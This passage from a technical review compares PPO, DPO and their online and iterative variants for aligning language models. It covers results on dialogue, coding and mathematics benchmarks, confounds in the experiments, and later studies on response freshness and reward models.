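The moving reference has been tested least, but the main later test supports it. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. Replacing a fixed reference with a moving one raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%, though they still needed a small KL penalty, applied token by token, to prevent collapse. WARP, an earlier method that combines a moving reference with a penalty on the whole response, reached only 10.6%. Xu and colleagues also subtracted the penalty from the reward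 for the whole response and still saw gains, so WARP's failure probably depends on the task or on other features of the method. Some newer methods avoid the issue by leaving the reference model out of the objective, including DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that Liu and colleagues describe.

### The headline results

For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 comparisons between assistant responses. GPT-4 then judged the trained models on 100 prompts. It was shown each pair of responses in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. People also judged the same matchups.

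| Matchup | Judge | PPO wins | Ties | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO | GPT-4 | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| PPO against DPO | People | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| PPO against iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| PPO against iterative DPO | People | 38 | 29 | 33 |

PPO led in every comparison, but by modest margins. If two models were equally good, a gap as wide as 42 to 30 would occur about one time in five. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges only about 60% of the time. The human judges favored PPO over iterative DPO by 38 to 33, a lead too small to show which is better.

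Reduced data coverage hurt both methods. When Xu et al. trained on only a subset of HH-RLHF, the reward fell from 0.718 to 0.602 for PPO and from 0.615 to 0.544 for DPO. The SFT model scored 0.532, so PPO lost about 62% of its gain over SFT and DPO lost about 86%.

On APPS the gap grew with the size of the model. The results below are pass@5.

| Code Llama | Level | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
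| 7B | Introductory | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| | Interview | 7.8% | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| | Competition | 2.8% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 13B | Introductory | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| | Interview | 8.7% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| | Competition | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| 34B | Introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| | Interview | 10.1% | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| | Competition | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Iterative DPO lowered the SFT model's score at every model size and difficulty level. At 34 billion parameters, PPO nearly doubled the SFT model's score on interview problems and more than doubled it on competition problems.

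The most striking result was on CodeContest, which is scored by 10@1k. The model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, runs them on the public tests in the problem description, and submits ten for hidden tests. It solves the problem if any of the ten passes. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama scored 15.2% after SFT, 0.0% after DPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and 22.4% after PPO. The previous best was 16.4%, from DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode, which used clustering to choose which programs to submit. PPO's lead over AlphaCode amounts to about ten of the 165 test problems. AlphaCode also had a different base model and wrote C++ as well as Python, so the lead cannot be attributed to PPO alone.

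The abstract's claim that PPO can "surpass other alignment methods in all cases" is too strong. On SafeRLHF, iterative DPO had a slightly higher safety rate than PPO with both Llama 2 (99.9% against 99.5%) and Llama 1 (100.0% against 98.6%), and with Llama 1 its responses were also less harmful. On APPS, PPO scored slightly below plain SFT at 7 billion parameters. The APPS result counts against the claim only if SFT is an alignment method, but it shows that the PPO recipe could fail to improve a small model.

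### Why the code comparison is hard to interpret

On CodeContest, PPO trained the model on its own programs, with a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. DPO trained the model on correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset. A gap in their results could therefore come from the algorithm, from training on the model's own mistakes, or from both.

Like PPO, iterative DPO used the model's own programs and real test results, which seems to make the comparison fairer. But on APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled only five programs per problem, and when all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the winner. The 13-billion-parameter SFT model solved only about 13% of the test problems in five attempts, so unless it found the training problems much easier, most winning programs probably came from the dataset. In those pairs, a human wrote the winner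 and the model wrote the loser, so DPO could lower its loss by learning to tell the two styles apart, without learning what made a program correct.

The problem would be worse on CodeContest if Xu et al. built the pairs the same way. The SFT model solved 0.9% of problems there in ten attempts, so nearly every winner would have come from the dataset. Iterative DPO's 3.2% would then be weak evidence of how DPO performs on fresh responses.

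PPO also trained for longer, making 16 passes over the programming problems while DPO made only one. Xu and colleagues explain the single pass by saying that DPO's performance deteriorated during training. This is a reasonable explanation for not repeating passes over the same pairs, which would probably have done further damage, but it doesn't address the difference in feedback. PPO generated new programs on every pass, so it received test results on at least 16 programs per problem, compared with five in a round of iterative DPO. Xu and colleagues also used validation problems to choose PPO's best checkpoint.

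Xu and colleagues gave DPO's settings less attention than PPO's. They tried several batch sizes for DPO and reported the best, but they give only one learning rate, 1e-6, which is twice the rate Lambert had cited a few months earlier from successful DPO runs. With β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, DPO averaged 12.6%, 12.0% and 12.3% on APPS with the 13-billion-parameter model, while PPO averaged 14.1%, 15.1% and 14.9%. A poor choice of β within this range therefore doesn't explain the gap on APPS. They did not repeat the test on CodeContest, where DPO collapsed.

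The same experiment raises a difficulty for their theory. With β at 0, PPO has no KL penalty, yet it scored 0.705 on dialogue, far above DPO's best of 0.611, so the penalty on fresh responses cannot be the main reason for PPO's lead there. The penalty mattered more on APPS, where removing it reduced PPO's average from 15.1% to 13.0%, only slightly above the SFT model.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. They did not study how to train a good reward model, although PPO and iterative DPO both depend on one for dialogue. They also used true test results on code, which they say does not affect their conclusions. But using them limits how far the code results apply to preference training, because a policy that learns from true test results has no reward model to exploit. The largest gaps between PPO and DPO therefore come from tasks where PPO's main weakness in ordinary RLHF is absent.

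The DPO model scored 0.0% on CodeContest, and Xu and colleagues report that after one pass it wrote many meaningless snippets of code, as one would expect of a policy that had moved probability to responses outside its data. But OOD exploitation in the sense of Theorem 4.1 also requires the policy to fit the preference pairs well. If training broke down because the learning rate was too high, the model could produce the same nonsense without fitting them. The paper doesn't report the final DPO loss or the probabilities of the correct and incorrect programs before and after training, which together would help to tell these explanations apart.

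## Later studies of whether the algorithm or the source of responses matters

No later study appears to have repeated Xu and colleagues' code experiment exactly. Researchers have instead tried to separate the effects of the training algorithm, how recently the responses were generated, and the model that judges them, all of which changed together in that experiment. Most of this work uses dialogue, general instructions or mathematics, so it provides only indirect evidence about the 2024 code results.

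### The same preference data, with DPO or PPO

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained DPO and PPO's reward model on the same labelled pairs, and used the same prompts for PPO. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and used five preference datasets, cutting the larger ones to about 61,000 pairs. They scored every model on 11 benchmarks, two of them for coding.

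| Preference data | DPO, overall | PPO, overall | DPO, coding | PPO, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, but by an average of only 0.7 points. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's overall score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

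PPO's largest lead over DPO was in coding, at 2.9 points. Averaged over the five datasets, DPO lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 43.5 and PPO raised it to 46.4, so more than half of the gap came from DPO making the model worse. Xu and colleagues had found the same pattern on a much larger scale. In this study, PPO used only a learned reward model, so its advantage on code does not depend entirely on access to test results.

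The other category averages are less informative. PPO led by 2.3 points on safety, but nearly all of that lead came from Chatbot Arena, where DPO lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO lowered it to 79.4. DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness.

If PPO benefits from a separate reward model, a better reward model should help it more. Ivison and colleagues tested this by replacing their 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion parameters. When the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 responses, the gain over the starting model was 10.3 points with the larger one and 5.8 with the smaller. After PPO training, however, the larger reward model improved the overall score only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 53% to 58%. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on more varied data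 did much better on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, but led to a slightly worse policy.

PPO can also learn from prompts that have no preference labels. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, it raised accuracy on that benchmark from 46% to 62%. But adding mathematics and coding prompts did not help in general, and with Llama 3 8B it lowered the overall score from 65.8 to 58.9. With the standard prompts, PPO scored 64.9 on that model using an 8-billion-parameter reward model, against 64.1 for DPO. (The text of the paper describes DPO as the better method there, but its results table shows the reverse.)

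These experiments compare PPO with DPO more fairly than the 2024 code comparison did, and they find a much smaller gap. They cannot show what causes the gap, because PPO still trained on fresh responses and used a separate reward model, while DPO did neither.

### The same loss, with old or fresh responses

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the loss fixed and changed where the responses came from. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between the two responses' log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of rewarding ever larger differences.

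An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model was used in place of human judgement, first to relabel the pairs in four public datasets and later to evaluate the trained policies, which had 770 million parameters. The offline policies were trained on the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, a 770-million-parameter preference model was first trained on those same pairs and then labelled new responses throughout training, so online training used no extra golden labels.

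Online training gave better results at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best policy beat the best offline policy on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tang and colleagues searched over settings for the offline runs but not for the online ones, so poor tuning of the offline method probably doesn't explain the difference.

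They then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. For most tasks, training on the shuffled pairs barely improved on ordinary offline training, even though the prompts, responses and labels were the same as in the online run.

A likely reason is that the pairs no longer matched the policy's own responses. Early in training, the policy would be trained on pairs that only a much later version would generate. It could lower its loss by changing the relative probability of two responses it almost never gave, with little direct effect on the ones it did give. Mild shuffling did no harm, so the responses need to be recent but don't have to come from the current policy.

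This counts against the idea that online training wins simply because its data covers more responses. It does not refute Song and colleagues' coverage theorems, because Tang and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the set of responses in the training data, while Song and colleagues' condition limits the ratio of a policy's probability for any response to π_ref's. Adding the responses from an online run to a dataset does not limit that ratio for responses still missing from it. The theorems also describe policies that have nearly minimised their loss, whereas shuffling changes the course of training.

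Training on better responses did not close the gap between offline and online training either. Tang and colleagues generated response pairs with the final online policies and had the golden model label them, but offline policies trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that DPO needs a starting model close to its data.

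On Chatbot Arena, however, shuffled data came close to matching online training. It also matched online training when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only trains the model to imitate the better of two responses. As the policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online data narrowed on two of the three tasks tested. Coverage may therefore explain more of the difference between offline and online training for large models than it did for the 770-million-parameter ones.

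### Different losses, at several levels of freshness

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied both the loss and the freshness of the responses. Working mainly at Meta, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and with GRPO, the relative of PPO that has no value network. In their version, the advantage of each of N responses to a prompt is

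$$A(y_i) = r(y_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(y_j)$$

If two of eight answers to a math problem are correct and each correct answer gets a reward of 1, the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the others have an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The DPO experiments varied s, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Online DPO refreshes this model after every update (s = 1), while offline DPO never does, so all its responses come from the starting model. An automatic answer checker supplied the rewards for mathematics, and a public reward model supplied them for general instructions, where no checker exists. The mathematics and instruction results below come from separate training runs, and GPT-4 judged the responses on the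 instruction benchmarks.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

On mathematics, training on fresher responses raised DPO's score by about four to five points over offline DPO, and the differences among the semi-online and online methods were small enough to be noise. On instruction following, fresher responses raised DPO's AlpacaEval score by 25 points or more. Online DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval, but GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, so neither loss is clearly better.

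This is the strongest evidence that the source of the responses matters more than the choice between DPO and a PPO-style loss. The offline and online DPO runs used the same kind of judge, so access to a reward model cannot explain the difference between them. One remaining confound is that, in some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference policy whenever they refreshed the generating model. On mathematics, keeping the reference fixed made online DPO's responses collapse in length, so part of the benefit may depend on updating the reference.

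Training on fresh responses did not prevent the model from losing skills that the reward didn't measure. Online DPO on general instructions alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while training on general instructions and math together gave a score of 57.3.

### Why DPO worked here after failing on code

Iterative DPO also used fresh responses in Xu and colleagues' experiments, yet it made Code Llama worse on APPS. Nobody has directly tested why the later results differ, so the explanations here are conjecture.

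The starting model was stronger relative to its task, so more of its own responses were correct and could serve as good examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already solved 47% of Math500 problems in one attempt, while the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama solved about 13% of APPS problems in five attempts.

The two studies also built their preference pairs differently. Lanchantin and colleagues drew both responses from the model and skipped any problem for which it gave no correct answer or no incorrect one. Xu and colleagues used human solutions in place of the missing responses, so style may have revealed which response was preferred.

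How often the generating model was refreshed is a weaker explanation. Xu and colleagues refreshed it only between rounds, but on mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. The frequency may matter more on other tasks, since Lanchantin and colleagues found refreshing every 100 updates too unstable for general instructions.

Results on code give some support to the explanation based on pairs. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, had each model write eight programs per problem, ran them against tests and paired one correct program with one incorrect one. About 3,000 such pairs were enough to improve all three models they tried. CodeLlama-Instruct 7B, for example, rose from 39.0% to 42.7% on HumanEval and from 54.8% to 57.1% on MBPP, both benchmarks of short Python problems. Training it to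 imitate only the correct programs lowered its HumanEval score to 36.0%, so the incorrect programs were useful too.

Miao and colleagues then swapped the pairs between two of the models. DeepSeek-Coder improved on all four benchmarks with its own pairs, but ended below its starting score on three of them with CodeQwen1.5's pairs. CodeQwen1.5 still improved with DeepSeek-Coder's pairs, but by less than with its own. The differences are small, often only a few problems, and these benchmarks are much easier than CodeContest. Miao and colleagues argue that PPO's rewards for code are too coarse, but they did not run PPO, so their results don't show which method is better.

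DPO may have a further weakness on code. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) notes that a correct program and a faulty one often share most of their tokens. Its method, *IterPref*, pairs each debugged program with the version before the fix and penalises only the tokens responsible for the error. *Focused-DPO* (2025) similarly concentrates training on the points where programs tend to go wrong, and it outperformed standard DPO in that paper's own tests.

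### How much depends on the judge

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, September 2026) attributes more of iterative DPO's advantage to the separate preference model used to judge responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai trained a preference model and a DPO policy from the same starting checkpoint on the same pairs. The preference model estimated preferences more accurately than the policy's implicit reward did, and it was better at picking the best and worst of several new responses.

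Their offline method, DP3O, passes this information to the policy without generating any new responses. Standard DPO treats the preferred response as certain to be better. DP3O replaces that certainty with the target

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{p}$$

where p̂ is the preference model's estimate of the probability that y_w is better, and α sets how much weight the original label keeps. With α at 1, the method is ordinary DPO. If α is 0 and p̂ is 0.6, the policy learns a 60% preference and stops there, whereas a lone hard label would keep rewarding it for widening the gap.

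With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, the average win rate was 63.3% for DPO, 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O comparable to iterative DPO, but in this test it closed only half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO, while taking 42% less training time than iterative DPO. Fresh responses could account for the other half. That would be consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that training on shuffled data, labeled by a separate preference model, still fell short of online training.

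Training on fresh responses can also do harm when the judge that labels them is unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the preference labels, iterative DPO's average win rate fell to 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for DPO and 39.9% for DP3O. The preference model had learned from the flipped labels, and iterative DPO kept using that model to judge new responses.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows why neither method should always do better. It examines misspecified models, meaning those in which no setting of the parameters can represent the right answer. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which method does better depends on which model is misspecified. In this comparison, RLHF means only the two-stage approach that PPO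 uses.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy cannot | RLHF does at least as well, even against online DPO | Either can win |

When the reward model is accurate but the policy is too limited, RLHF finds the best policy available, while DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best fits the preferences, which may not earn the most reward. When the reward model is the limited one, DPO has an advantage because it doesn't use one. When both are limited in equivalent ways, RLHF and standard DPO perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform both. Shi and colleagues confirmed the main patterns in experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, where they limited the policy or the reward model by freezing parts of it.

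They also find that a reward model can need much less data than DPO, even when neither the reward model nor the policy is misspecified. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy chooses one token at a time and has to account for how each token affects the reward of everything that may follow. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. In their two-token example, only k of d features determine part of the reward. With n preference pairs, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d / n. Ignoring constants, 10 relevant features out of 10,000 give about 92 / n for the reward model and 10,000 / n for DPO. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues observed more accurate preference models.

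Shi and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' results as a case where RLHF outperforms DPO because the reward is perfect. This is a plausible alternative to OOD exploitation as an explanation for the code experiments, where PPO learned from real test results. But the theory predicts only which method can do no worse, not the size of the gap, so it does not explain a fall to 0.0% on CodeContest. The theory is also compatible with Lanchantin and colleagues' results, in which online DPO matched GRPO under a reliable answer checker.

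### Research agents and developers' pipelines

Online training is slow and expensive for agents that search the web because it requires fresh responses. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimate in *OffSeeker* that 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees and that each step takes 20 to 30 minutes. They trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent without online reinforcement learning. After SFT, the agent attempted each task several times, and another language model scored the attempts. They then trained the agent with DPO on about 21,000 pairs of good and bad attempts.

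DPO improved the agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, its score rose from 47.6 to 51.5. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, still scored higher on three of the six. The two agents had different training data, so this comparison is weak evidence about the algorithms. Zhou and colleagues also list scores for WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent that gained 6.7 to 15.8 points on four benchmarks from reinforcement learning. DPO is useful for agents, but these results do not show that it can replace online training.

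Meta's developers tried PPO for Llama 3 but chose DPO, which they found needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). They trained in several rounds, mainly on recent preference data collected with the best models from earlier rounds, so their method was closer to iterative DPO than to training once on a fixed public dataset.

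Other developers use both kinds of training. Ai2, the institute behind Tülu, trained its Olmo 3 models (2025) with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For the reasoning models, each DPO pair contrasted a strong model's response with a much weaker model's, so neither came from the model in training. The reasoning models trained on their own newly generated responses only during reinforcement learning.
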